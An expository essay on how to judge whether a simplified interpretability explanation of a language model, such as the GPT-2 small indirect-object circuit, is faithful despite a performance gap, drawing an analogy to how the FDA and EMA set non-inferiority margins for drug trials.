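# How large a performance gap a faithful interpretability explanation may have

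## What a simplified explanation is and how its gap from the model is measured

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the computation inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a network's designers decide how it learns but not what it learns. Training produces numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that nobody can read directly. So researchers replace the network with something simpler, such as a small subset of its parts or a rewriting of its internal activity into pieces that a person can name. The trained network is the *full model*, and the simpler object is the *explanation*.

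A simplified explanation almost never performs exactly like the full model. It is hard to say how large this *gap* can be before the explanation stops being faithful, meaning that it no longer describes what the full model does. Requiring no gap at all would not help, because only the full model is certain to match itself everywhere, and it explains nothing. Drug regulators have argued for decades over a similar question, which is how much worse than an established treatment a new one can be and still count as no worse.

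### A circuit and how researchers run it

The most studied case comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They examined how GPT-2 small, an early language model that is tiny by current standards, does one narrow task. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification, and it requires the model to pick the person in the sentence who is not the giver. Wang and colleagues generated examples from 15 sentence templates, filling in names, places and objects at random.

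The measure of the model's performance was the *logit difference*. A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. Because the conversion is exponential, a difference of $d$ makes the right name $e^d$ times as probable as the wrong one. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

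GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons that transforms the information at each position. Every component adds its output to a running total that later components read. A *circuit* is a subset of these components and the connections between them that is claimed to be responsible for a task. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 attention heads, each included only at the positions where it contributes to the task. These make up 1.1% of all head-position pairs in the model. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. Two more heads make the right answer less likely.

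A list of components is not yet something one can run. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, spell out the problem: if a component inside the circuit normally reads from one outside it, and the connection is gone, what should it read instead? It needs some number. *Ablation* means supplying a substitute that removes the outside component's contribution, and there are three common ways to do it:

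- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over some collection of inputs.
- Resample ablation sets it to the value the component takes on one other input, such as the same sentence with different names.

Zero ablation is the simplest choice and the hardest to defend. There is no reason to think that zero is a neutral state for a component, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, and later components may rely on its usual average value. Mean and resample ablation keep the network closer to its ordinary working range, but they test something narrower. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain that these two methods delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs and leave whatever is constant. For example, a circuit for Mary and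 John has to include the machinery that decides a name should come next under zero ablation, but not under mean ablation, which leaves that decision in place. The choice of ablation therefore partly determines which task the circuit is tested on, and this affects its score.

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, with averages taken over sentences from the same templates but with three unrelated names in each. This kept the grammar but removed the information about which name appears twice. They ran the model with the 26 heads computing as usual and every other head held at its average. The logit difference was about 3.10, which is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, and they reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the full model's performance.

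The 87% figure overstates the 26 heads' contribution a little, because Wang and colleagues left every MLP in the network intact during this test. When they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

### Sparse autoencoders and replacement models

Attention heads and whole MLPs are coarse units, and single neurons are often no better, because one neuron may respond to several things that have nothing to do with one another. A *decomposition* rewrites the network's activity, or its weights, as many simpler parts of which few are active at once. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network that learns to rebuild the activations $\mathbf{x}$ at one place in the full model from a few entries in a large dictionary of features:

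$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a feature, which ideally stands for something a person can recognise, such as "plural subject". The coefficients $f_i$ are mostly zero, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is what the features don't capture. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on a model with 70 million parameters, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance.

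A small error in one part of a network can have a large effect on its output. To measure the effect, researchers swap the simplified parts into the network and run the result, called a *replacement model*. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic trained a dictionary of sparse features to predict the outputs of a model's MLPs, then replaced the MLPs with these features and left the attention layers running as before. On an 18-layer model, their largest version had the same most likely next word as the full model on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because they kept only prompts where the full model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%. The outputs differ partly because errors compound, as each layer receives slightly wrong inputs from the layer below, of a kind that never came up in training.

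*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes two gaps, reconstruction and replacement. *Reconstruction* is how closely the simplified part reproduces the original part's output. *Replacement* is how closely the whole model behaves like the original once the simplified parts are in it. Replacement results also depend on how the test is run. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes swapping out one layer at a time, swapping all of them while feeding each the original model's clean activations, and swapping all of them while letting errors pass to later layers. A reconstruction that exactly copied each MLP's computation would do about equally well in all three tests, so a large spread between the results suggests that the reconstruction isn't copying that computation accurately.

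Ameisen and colleagues eliminate the gap on a single prompt by adding the explanation's error back in at every layer and holding the attention patterns fixed, which makes the outputs match the full model's exactly. They note that this does not guarantee the same mechanism, so the explanation could still be wrong about how the model reached its output. To test the explanation, they perturb individual features and check whether the full model responds as predicted.

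### Turning the gap into a number

The most common measure today is the *retained share*. Write $m$ for the performance measure, which is often the logit difference:

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{m(\text{explanation}) - m(\text{baseline})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{baseline})}$$

The *baseline* is the performance that counts as zero, usually that of the model with everything relevant ablated. Marks and colleagues, who use mean ablation, describe it as the model's "prior" performance, meaning what the model can do with information about the task but none about the particular input. An explanation's share is 0 if it scores the same as the baseline and 1 if it scores the same as the full model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) adopted the formula for *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, because it gives 0 and 1 these fixed meanings. Barez and colleagues give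 the same formula for sparse autoencoders, with the model's prediction loss in place of $m$.

Wang and colleagues' 87% is the ratio 3.10/3.56. Unlike a retained share, it has no baseline subtracted, which is the same as assuming a baseline of zero. That assumption is probably harmless for this task. With every head at its average, no information about who appears twice can reach the end of the sentence, so the two names should score about the same. The assumption could matter for other tasks. For example, if the fully ablated model had scored 1.00 here, the same circuit would have a retained share of (3.10 − 1.00)/(3.56 − 1.00), or 82%.

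The baseline also has to remove the same things as the circuit run, but it does not always. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), the baseline run ablates all attention heads and MLP neurons. The circuit run ablates only MLP neurons outside the circuit and leaves the attention heads and the first 16 layers intact. A circuit with no neurons would keep those heads and layers, and could well score above zero.

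The share can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the full model barely beats the baseline, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can take almost any value. An explanation can also outscore the full model, for example by leaving out heads that push against the right answer, as two heads in GPT-2 small do. Mueller and colleagues note that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two different aims: finding the parts that help with a task, and finding every part that affects it, whether helpful or not. A share of 1.2 is a success under the first aim, but under the second it is as far from the target as 0.8.

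The *absolute difference in score*, which ignores direction, suits the second aim. Wang and colleagues calculated their 0.46 by averaging the logit difference over all the examples, separately for the model and the circuit, and taking the absolute difference between the two averages. Shi and colleagues take the absolute difference on each example and then average, so that examples where the circuit scores too high don't cancel those where it scores too low.

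Both measures look only at the score for a task. *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, compares the whole output. If the full model gives each possible next word $v$ the probability $P(v)$ and the explanation gives it $Q(v)$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. It grows fastest when the explanation gives almost no probability to a word that the full model rates as likely. If an explanation gets the comparison between "Mary" and "John" right but wrongly favours "the" over both, the error affects KL divergence but not the logit difference. This sensitivity to other words is also the argument against using KL divergence for narrow tasks. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) generally recommends the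 logit difference because it controls for things one does not want to measure, but accepts KL divergence as reasonable too.

The coarsest measure is *agreement on the top answer*, the share of inputs on which the explanation and the full model have the same most likely next word. This differs from the explanation's accuracy, because a faithful explanation should also make the full model's mistakes. Agreement is easy to understand, but it misses any change too small to alter the top answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns against relying on such all-or-nothing measures and advises using several measures, including at least one continuous one.

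These measures give different sizes for the same gap, as a made-up prompt shows. Suppose the full model's logit difference is exactly 3.56, the circuit's is exactly 3.10, and Mary and John are the only possible next words. The full model then gives "Mary" a probability of 97.2%, and the circuit gives it 95.7%.

| Measure | Perfect match | This prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Retained share (baseline 0) | 1 | 0.87 |
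| Absolute difference in score | 0 | 0.46 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.003 |
| Same top answer | yes | yes |

An eighth of the performance is missing on the first row, and on the last nothing is. (GPT-2 small really gives the right name a probability of only 49% on average and spreads much of the rest over other words, so the true KL divergence would depend on what happens to those as well.)

Two further criteria are *completeness*, meaning that the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, and *minimality*, meaning that it contains nothing unnecessary. Wang and colleagues needed to test completeness because GPT-2 small has backup heads. When they knocked out the heads that copy the name to the output, other heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%. A circuit can therefore match the full model while leaving out components the model uses. Their test removes the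 same heads from the circuit and the full model, then checks whether the two still score alike. They did for most removals, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the scores 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the original logit difference. A cruder circuit, which omitted the backup heads and the heads that lower the logit difference, had a gap of just 0.1 when compared with the full model in the ordinary way. The better circuit's gap was 0.46, yet the cruder one was much easier to show incomplete.

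Later work often tests completeness more simply, by ablating the circuit and running what remains. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a perfect circuit has a retained share of 1, and the model without it has a retained share of 0. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) just reports the fraction of the model's connections that the circuit keeps as its measure of minimality.

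Smaller circuits are easier to read but usually retain less of the model's performance. For the task of making a verb agree with its subject, Marks and colleagues chose a circuit of 86 parts, small enough to annotate by hand, with a retained share of 0.21. That figure does not establish whether the circuit explains a fifth of the behaviour or fails to explain it. Wang and colleagues described their circuit's shortfall as "only 13%" of the full model's score. Every measure here can produce such a figure, but it is unclear what would justify calling the gap small. Barez and colleagues concede that the thresholds for success in their own scheme for evaluating interpretability methods "may lack theoretical grounding".

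## How drug regulators justify a margin

A drug regulator who accepts a new treatment as "not much worse" than an established one needs a number for "not much" and a reason for choosing it. This number, the *margin*, is the largest loss of effect considered unimportant. The company running the trial must set it before seeing any results.

The parts of such a trial correspond fairly well to those of an interpretability test. The established treatment, or *comparator*, corresponds to the full model, the new drug to the explanation, and a placebo to the baseline. The main difference is that researchers can always run an ablated network as the baseline, whereas these trials usually have no placebo group. Much of the regulators' statistical method compensates for the missing group.

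### Why a trial may aim for "not much worse"

*Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, gives ethics as the usual reason for leaving out the placebo. When an existing treatment prevents death or irreversible injury, doctors cannot withhold it from half their patients to compare the new drug with a placebo. They can give every patient either the existing treatment or the new drug and try to show that the new drug is better. But many useful drugs treat the disease only about as well as the old one and have milder side effects or are easier to take, and a trial that required superiority would reject them.

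Demanding no loss at all would reject even new drugs that are as good as the existing one, as the European Medicines Agency explains in its *Guideline on the Choice of the Non-Inferiority Margin* (2005). By chance alone, an equally good drug will look worse half the time. A larger trial reduces the uncertainty about the difference but never removes it, so ruling out every degree of inferiority would require an infinitely large trial, and some margin above zero is unavoidable. The agency concedes that this makes the term "non-inferior" slightly misleading, because the trial shows only that the new drug is not worse by more than the margin.

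### The confidence-interval rule

A trial estimates the difference between two drugs and gives a 95% confidence interval around the estimate. If the trial were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. Suppose higher scores are better and the difference is the new drug's score minus the comparator's. With a margin of $\Delta$, the new drug counts as non-inferior if the whole interval lies above $-\Delta$. A drug that is really worse by exactly $\Delta$ has a 2.5% chance of passing, and a drug that is worse by more has a smaller chance.

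Three invented trials show how a margin of 4 points works. In the first, the confidence interval for the difference runs from −3 to 3, and the new drug passes. The second has fewer patients, and its interval runs from −6 to 6. The estimated difference is again zero, but the drug fails because the trial has not ruled out a loss of 5 points. In the third, the interval runs from −3 to −1, and the drug passes even though the trial has shown it to be worse than the comparator. The FDA illustrates the same possibility, and in 2005 the European Medicines Agency accepted that anyone who finds such a result unacceptable has chosen the wrong margin.

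The small trial shows how the rule differs from an ordinary significance test. A small or noisy trial will often find no significant difference between two drugs even when one is worse, and a company could present that result as evidence that they are alike. Under the confidence-interval rule, imprecision counts against the new drug. The rule does not help if the trial lacked *assay sensitivity*, the ability to distinguish a good drug from a poor one.

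*Equivalence* is a stricter claim that adds a limit on the other side, so the interval has to lie between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. The standard test for it is called TOST, for two one-sided tests. Regulators mostly ask for equivalence when a company has made a near-copy of a biological medicine, because an effect stronger than the original's would also suggest that the copy is different. An explanation that outscores the full model raises the same issue if it is meant to describe everything the model does.

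### Absolute and relative efficacy

What a margin has to guarantee depends on the trial's aim. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) distinguishes two aims. *Absolute efficacy* means that the new drug is better than a placebo. Nobody in the trial takes a placebo, so this is shown indirectly, by combining the new trial's comparison of the two drugs with old trials that compared the comparator with a placebo. *Relative efficacy* means that the new drug is not worse than the comparator by more than a clinically acceptable amount. The agency commonly expects companies to show this where patients need a certain amount of the comparator's effect to avoid serious, long-term or irreversible harm.

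A margin for absolute efficacy needs a statistical justification. It must be small enough that a drug which passes would also have beaten a placebo, and the earlier placebo-controlled trials provide the evidence for that. A margin for relative efficacy needs a clinical justification, meaning a reason to think patients could lose that much of the effect without it mattering. Data on how far the comparator beats a placebo cannot provide that reason. The clinical margin should also be small enough to establish absolute efficacy, so the agency expects trials of relative efficacy to need more patients.

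The European Medicines Agency took comments on the 2025 draft until 31 May 2026 and still listed it as a draft in August 2026. The 2005 guideline stands until a final version replaces it. In 2005 the agency thought the most common aim of these trials was probably to show no important loss against the comparator. In the draft, the emphasis shifts to absolute efficacy as the typical aim, and relative efficacy is only "sometimes relevant".

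The FDA, whose 2016 guidance is final, makes nearly the same distinction with two margins:

- $M_1$ is the entire effect that the comparator is assumed to have in the new trial. Ruling out a loss of $M_1$ shows that the new drug has some effect.
- $M_2$ is the largest loss of that effect that would be clinically acceptable. It can never be larger than $M_1$.

The FDA enforces $M_1$ more strictly than $M_2$. If a trial fails to rule out a loss of $M_1$, the drug has not been shown to work, and the agency would rarely accept it. But if a trial was designed to rule out a loss of 50% of the comparator's effect and could rule out only a loss of 52%, the agency may still accept the drug, because $M_2$ is a matter of judgment.

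EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, objected to that judgment in its comments on the FDA's 2010 draft. It argued that meeting $M_1$ should be enough, just as showing an effect above zero is enough in a placebo-controlled trial. It also considered the choice of $M_2$ subjective and in many cases poorly understood. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reported that the final version contained no new definition. The FDA's reply is that these trials have no placebo group because denying patients the comparator's benefit would be wrong, and that approving a drug that loses most of that benefit would usually be wrong for the same reason. This answer seems good for fatal diseases but weaker where the comparator only relieves symptoms.

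A claim that an explanation is faithful resembles relative efficacy much more than absolute efficacy. Nobody doubts that Wang and colleagues' circuit, which gets 87% of GPT-2 small's score, does better than a model with every attention head ablated. The missing 13% needs defending, and regulators rely on judgment for that part of the problem.

### The fixed-margin method

The European Medicines Agency illustrates the standard method with invented numbers. In past trials the comparator beat a placebo by an estimated 13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 16. The method then has four steps:

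1. Take the lower end of that interval, 10, as a cautious estimate of the comparator's effect. This is the largest margin that could establish absolute efficacy. If the comparator beats a placebo by at least 10 points, and the new drug is less than 10 points worse than the comparator, then the new drug beats a placebo too.
2. Decide how much of the effect the new drug must preserve, and reduce the margin accordingly. A margin of 4 preserves at least (10 − 4)/10, or 60%.
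3. Run the new trial and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the new drug minus the comparator. In the example the new drug scores 5 points higher, and the interval runs from −1 to 11.
4. Compare the lower end of the new interval with the margin. Since −1 is above −4, the new drug is non-inferior, and it preserves at least 60% of the comparator's effect.

The method uses one 95% interval for the old trials and another for the new trial, so the FDA also calls it the 95%-95% method.

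The preserved fraction has the same form as an explanation's retained share, but the 60% is a cautious minimum. If the comparator's true effect were 13 points, a drug 4 points worse would preserve 69% of it. Wang and colleagues' 87% is not adjusted for uncertainty in this way.

The FDA describes its approval of reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. The comparator was an older clot-dissolving drug, streptokinase. Pooled trials showed that streptokinase lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, and the lower end of the interval, 2.1 points, became $M_1$. The agency then decided on clinical grounds that a new drug should not lose more than half of this benefit, so $M_2$ was 1.05 points. The new trial ruled out a death rate that much higher than streptokinase's, and the FDA approved reteplase.

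### The synthesis method

The alternative is to estimate the new drug's advantage over a placebo directly from both sets of trials. Write $T$, $C$ and $P$ for the average results with the new treatment, the comparator and the placebo. Then

$$T - P = (T - C) + (C - P)$$

The new trial estimates $T - C$ and the old trials estimate $C - P$. In the European example the sum is 5 + 13 = 18 points. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate tends to be off by chance, is 3.06 for the new trial and 1.53 for the old ones. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate.

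The two methods differ only in how they combine the standard errors. The fixed-margin method in effect adds them, which gives 4.59 and an interval for $T - P$ from 9.0 to 27.0. This amounts to assuming that both estimates are too favourable at once. The synthesis method treats the errors as independent, so that they partly cancel:

$$\sqrt{3.06^2 + 1.53^2} = 3.42$$

The interval then runs from 11.3 to 24.7. The synthesis method tests whether the new drug preserves a fraction $q$ of the comparator's effect by checking whether the whole interval for $(T - C) + (1 - q)(C - P)$ lies above zero. With $q$ at 0.6, the estimate is 5 + 0.4 × 13 = 10.2 and the interval runs from 4.1 to 16.3, so the drug passes.

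Both methods pass this drug, but they could disagree about a slightly weaker one. With the same standard errors, a new drug would have to score about 2.0 points above the comparator to pass the fixed-margin test, but only about 0.9 points above it to pass the synthesis test. (It has to look better than the comparator under either method because the trial in the example is small for a margin of 4.)

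The methods also control different errors. The fixed-margin method limits the chance of wrongly declaring the new drug non-inferior by the chosen margin to 2.5%. This figure takes the margin as given, so it does not measure the chance of a wrong conclusion about how the new drug compares with placebo, which also depends on the old trials. The synthesis method is intended to control the error rate of the whole indirect comparison with placebo, which combines the old and new trials.

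The two agencies recommend almost opposite uses for the synthesis method. The FDA prefers the fixed-margin method for $M_1$, where it wants extra caution, and suggests that synthesis may suit $M_2$. The European Medicines Agency might accept synthesis for absolute efficacy, given sufficient justification, but not for relative efficacy, because the method gives only a fraction of the effect to preserve, not a margin in points, deaths or any other unit of outcome. A doctor cannot judge whether losing 40% of an effect is acceptable without knowing how large the effect is. The European position seems stronger if $M_2$ is supposed to express a clinical judgment.

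### The constancy assumption

Both methods rely on the *constancy assumption* that the comparator works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones. Researchers cannot check this directly in a trial without a placebo group. The FDA gives the example of ACE inhibitors, which reduced deaths from heart failure in trials where patients also took diuretics and often digoxin. Doctors have since added other drugs to the standard treatment, and nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors still have the same effect when taken with them.

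Whether the comparator's effect is constant also depends on the unit used to measure it. In another of the FDA's examples, the comparator always reduces failures by a quarter. If 80% of patients fail on a placebo, 60% fail on the comparator, a difference of 20 percentage points. If only 20% fail on a placebo, 15% fail on the comparator, a difference of 5 points. A company that took a 20-point margin from the first group of patients and ran its trial in the second could wrongly conclude that a drug with no effect was non-inferior. A margin stated as a ratio would have avoided this error, because the comparator's proportional effect is the same in both groups. Interpretability researchers make a similar choice when they report either a retained share or an absolute difference in score.

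The FDA faced this problem when evaluating clot-dissolving drugs. Death rates in the placebo groups of the streptokinase trials were falling over time, so a reduction of 2.1 percentage points no longer looked safe to assume. For a later drug, tenecteplase, the agency used relative risk. The comparator, alteplase, cut the risk of death to at most 0.78 times the placebo risk. To keep half of that benefit, tenecteplase could have a risk of at most 0.89 times the placebo risk, which is 0.89/0.78, or 1.14, times alteplase's. The trial's upper limit for this ratio was 1.104, and the FDA approved tenecteplase.

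Preserving a fraction of the effect gives some protection when constancy fails. Suppose the comparator in the European example beats a placebo by only 7 points in the new trial, instead of at least 10. A drug that is 4 points worse than the comparator still beats a placebo by 3 points, although it preserves only 43% of the comparator's effect instead of the intended 60%. If the comparator's effect fell below 4 points, passing the test would no longer show that the drug beats a placebo. For this reason the European Medicines Agency usually expects the preserved fraction to be clearly above zero, even when the only aim is to show absolute efficacy. The fraction is then meant to guard against a wrong assumption rather than to reflect how large a loss patients can accept.

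The FDA tries to keep those two purposes separate. It advises against automatically halving the estimated effect because of doubts about constancy, and asks for adjustments that address specific concerns and use the available data. The clinical judgment about $M_2$ comes afterwards. Even so, the agency describes uncertainty about constancy as largely unquantifiable. A three-arm trial, which includes a placebo group, avoids most of the difficulty by measuring the comparator's effect in the same trial. Interpretability researchers can easily do the equivalent by running the full model, the explanation and the baseline on the same inputs. They need a constancy assumption only when they apply a margin from one task or model to another.

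### What counts as a clinical justification

The international guideline ICH E10, which the FDA also publishes, is older than the European and American guidelines, and both refer to it. ICH E10 limits the margin to the smallest effect that the comparator could reliably be expected to have in the planned trial. It calls for both "statistical reasoning and clinical judgment" in choosing the margin, but does not describe how to calculate it, and notes that there was little published experience. The later guidelines mostly agree about the statistical part but differ on the clinical part.

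In its 2025 draft, the European Medicines Agency asks companies to discuss earlier trials in the same disease, including trials where experts judged a difference of a certain size to be irrelevant. It recommends consulting experts or patient representatives, especially where evidence is sparse. A company can also relate the margin to outcomes that matter to patients, although this is harder when the trial's measure correlates poorly with those outcomes. Under the draft, the margin should be smaller than the minimal clinically important difference, a threshold published for some diseases that marks the smallest change that matters to patients. It should also be considerably smaller than the effect of the weakest treatment that doctors still accept as effective.

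The European Medicines Agency offered two more practical suggestions in 2005. If doctors already use several drugs interchangeably, a company could look at what is known about the differences between them and design its trial to give similar assurance about the new drug. If there is only one existing drug, the company could survey practitioners about which differences they consider unimportant and base the margin on a summary of their answers, provided the survey's wording didn't encourage large values.

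The FDA relies more on convention. In trials of heart drugs that count deaths and other major events, $M_2$ is usually half of $M_1$. In antibiotic trials it is commonly 10 to 15 percentage points, because antibiotics have large effects compared with no treatment. The agency wants stricter margins for irreversible outcomes such as death. It also acknowledges that heart trials seldom use a margin below 50% of the effect, even where a smaller one would be clinically reasonable, because the trial would become too large to run.

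The agencies' positions on three possible grounds for a margin are as follows.

| Possible ground | Europe, 2005 | US, 2016 | Europe, 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraction of the comparator's effect | Rejected | The usual way to set $M_2$ | Accepted as a safeguard for absolute efficacy, but not as a clinical reason by itself |
| The number of patients a company can recruit | Rejected | May count | Rejected |
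| An advantage elsewhere, such as better safety | May widen the margin | May widen the margin | An assumed advantage may not widen it |

The European argument about trial size is hard to rebut. As the European Medicines Agency wrote in 2005, the size of a study does not change which differences are clinically important. If no feasible trial can rule out a meaningful loss, both European texts recommend admitting that the evidence falls short rather than widening the margin so that the trial can meet it. The practical defence of the American approach is that a margin nobody can test keeps every new drug out. But a margin chosen partly for that reason is no longer "the largest loss that doesn't matter", and a reader who sees only the number cannot tell how much the trial's budget affected it.

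In 2005, the European Medicines Agency thought that an expected safety benefit could justify a wider margin for efficacy. A company that widened its margin on that basis would be relying on a benefit that might not exist. In the draft, the agency still allows that a modest loss of efficacy may be worth accepting for better safety, but it wants the company to demonstrate the benefit in the trial first. Regulators can then weigh that benefit against the measured loss when they decide on approval.

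Sometimes no clinical margin seems defensible, because the treatment prevents death, patients get no second chance, and setting a margin means declaring some number of extra deaths unimportant. The 2005 guideline allows an unusual alternative in extreme cases. The company runs a superiority trial but uses a weaker significance level than usual, for example 15% instead of 5%. The European Medicines Agency acknowledged that this only hides the margin. With the same data, an 85% interval might just reach zero while the 95% interval reaches −5, so passing at the weaker level is the same as passing a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5. The agency thought people might still find it easier to agree on a level of confidence than on a number of deaths.

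### How the precise question changes the margin

A trial's *estimand* is an exact statement of the quantity the trial is meant to estimate. It specifies the patients, the treatments, the outcome, how to summarise the outcome, and how to handle events after treatment starts that affect the result, such as patients stopping the drug or starting a second one. Under a treatment-policy strategy, statisticians count these patients' results whatever they did. Under a hypothetical strategy, they estimate what would have happened if nobody had stopped the drug or taken anything else.

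Mütze, Lynggaard and colleagues (2026), in *Estimands and the Choice of Non-Inferiority Margin under ICH E9(R1)*, showed how much the choice of strategy can matter. They pooled eight published trials of the weight-loss drug semaglutide that had each reported results under both strategies. Under the treatment-policy strategy, semaglutide reduced body weight by 10.9 percentage points more than a placebo (interval 8.85 to 13). Under the hypothetical strategy, the difference was 12.6 points (interval 10.3 to 14.8). The same trials therefore gave an $M_1$ of 8.85 or 10.3, depending on the strategy.

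Using the wrong figure could let through a drug that does not work. Suppose the new trial counts all patients, regardless of what they did, and semaglutide's effect on that basis is 8.85 points. A drug 9.5 points worse than semaglutide would be worse than a placebo, but it could still pass a margin of 10.3 in a large enough trial.

Even when two trials use the same treatment-policy estimand, their true effects can differ because more patients stop treatment in one than in the other. Mütze and colleagues simulated 150,000 patients on the drug and 150,000 on a placebo, and assumed that patients who had a disrupting event would from then on do as well as placebo patients on average. As such events became more common, the average weight loss in the drug group fell while the placebo group's stayed the same. The trial they were planning as an illustration also combined strategies in a way that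 none of the old trials had reported. It counted patients who stopped treatment but used the hypothetical strategy for other weight-loss treatments. They expected the right $M_1$ to lie between 8.85 and 10.3, and suggested taking the smaller value into discussions with clinicians.

A margin for a circuit similarly depends on the choice of ablation, so one justified under zero ablation may not apply under mean ablation.

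Before the 2025 draft, EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association, asked whether companies would need two estimands for the same outcome. In the draft, the European Medicines Agency answers that one primary estimand will usually be enough, but that absolute and relative efficacy might each need their own. When the question that matters most today differs from the one studied in the old trials, the agency generally prefers that companies address today's question, work out how much the mismatch could bias the result, and make the margin smaller to compensate.

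## The view that a fixed share of the model's performance is enough

A common view is that a circuit is faithful if it retains at least a fixed share of the model's performance, often 80% or 85%, whatever the task or model.

### The case for a share

A researcher studying a single circuit can examine its shortfall and argue about it directly, but this is impractical for dozens of circuits. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared circuits for ten tasks in five language models to see whether grammar and reasoning rely on separate mechanisms. They needed one rule for when a circuit was good enough, and they set the threshold at 85% of the model's performance.

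A rule in raw units would be hard to apply across different tasks and stages of training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) measured two of its four tasks by logit difference and the other two by a difference in probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. A gap of 0.5 may be minor in logit difference but is very large in probability. The study also followed models through training, starting before they could do the tasks. Under a fixed tolerance of 0.5, an empty circuit would pass whenever the full model scored below 0.5. A share avoids both problems because it always compares the circuit with what the full model can do on that task at that point in training. A share of zero also has a clear meaning, which is that the circuit recovers none of the model's performance.

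Measuring the share of performance that a circuit retains can also expose failures that comparing its components with those of a known circuit would miss. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compared automatically discovered circuits with circuits that researchers had found by hand. For indirect object identification, the smallest circuit from one automatic method that contained at least 90% of the hand-found components retained 0% of the model's performance. On the "greater-than" task, where the model must complete a phrase like "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, the equivalent circuit retained 51%.

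Medicine offers a precedent, where a new drug must preserve a certain fraction of an existing drug's effect. For heart drugs, the FDA usually asks for half, so requiring a circuit to preserve 80% of the model's performance is stricter.

The precedent doesn't justify any particular number, but Tigges and colleagues give a reason for theirs. They looked for the smallest circuit with at least 80% of the full model's performance, and wrote that a threshold this high "gives us confidence" that the circuit captures most of the mechanisms the model uses. They are inferring a share of the mechanism from a share of the performance, and the two can differ widely. If 90% of the components can produce none of the performance, then performance is not spread evenly over components, and a circuit with 80% of the performance could be missing much more than a fifth of what the model does.

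Adding parts to a circuit can lower the share of the model's performance it retains. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, built greater-than circuits for a version of GPT-2 small by adding connections in order of estimated importance. The circuit with 2,000 connections retained a share of 0.94, while the circuit with those 2,000 and another 2,000 retained 0.87. A 90% threshold would accept the smaller circuit and reject the larger one, although the larger one leaves out less of the model. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a definitive way to check that a circuit is complete, and that researchers rarely use Wang and colleagues' test, the most thorough one, because it is complex and demanding to run.

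### Thresholds in use

Other recent studies have chosen quite different levels. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studies how small language models notice arithmetic errors, and requires circuits to score between 99% and 101% of the full model's score. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) looks for the circuits behind factual gendered predictions ("the woman ... she") and stereotyped ones ("the nurse ... she"), and accepts 80%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* combines a requirement on accuracy with one on KL divergence. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains a model further so that a behaviour depends on fewer of its parts, allows a fixed drop in accuracy instead of requiring a share.

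| Study | What the circuit must achieve | Reason given for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Bertolazzi and colleagues, 2025 | 99–101% of the full model's logit difference | None |
| Hanna and colleagues, 2025 | 85% of performance | None |
| Veloso and Schütze, 2026 | At least 80% of performance | None |
| *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026 | At least 80% of accuracy, and KL divergence below 0.5 | None beyond calling these minimum criteria |
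| *Circuit Condensation*, 2026 | Accuracy within 0.05 of the full model's | Every method being compared gets the same allowance |
| Elimadi, 2026 | 85% of performance | Below this, a set of connections does not reproduce the behaviour well enough to be a circuit |

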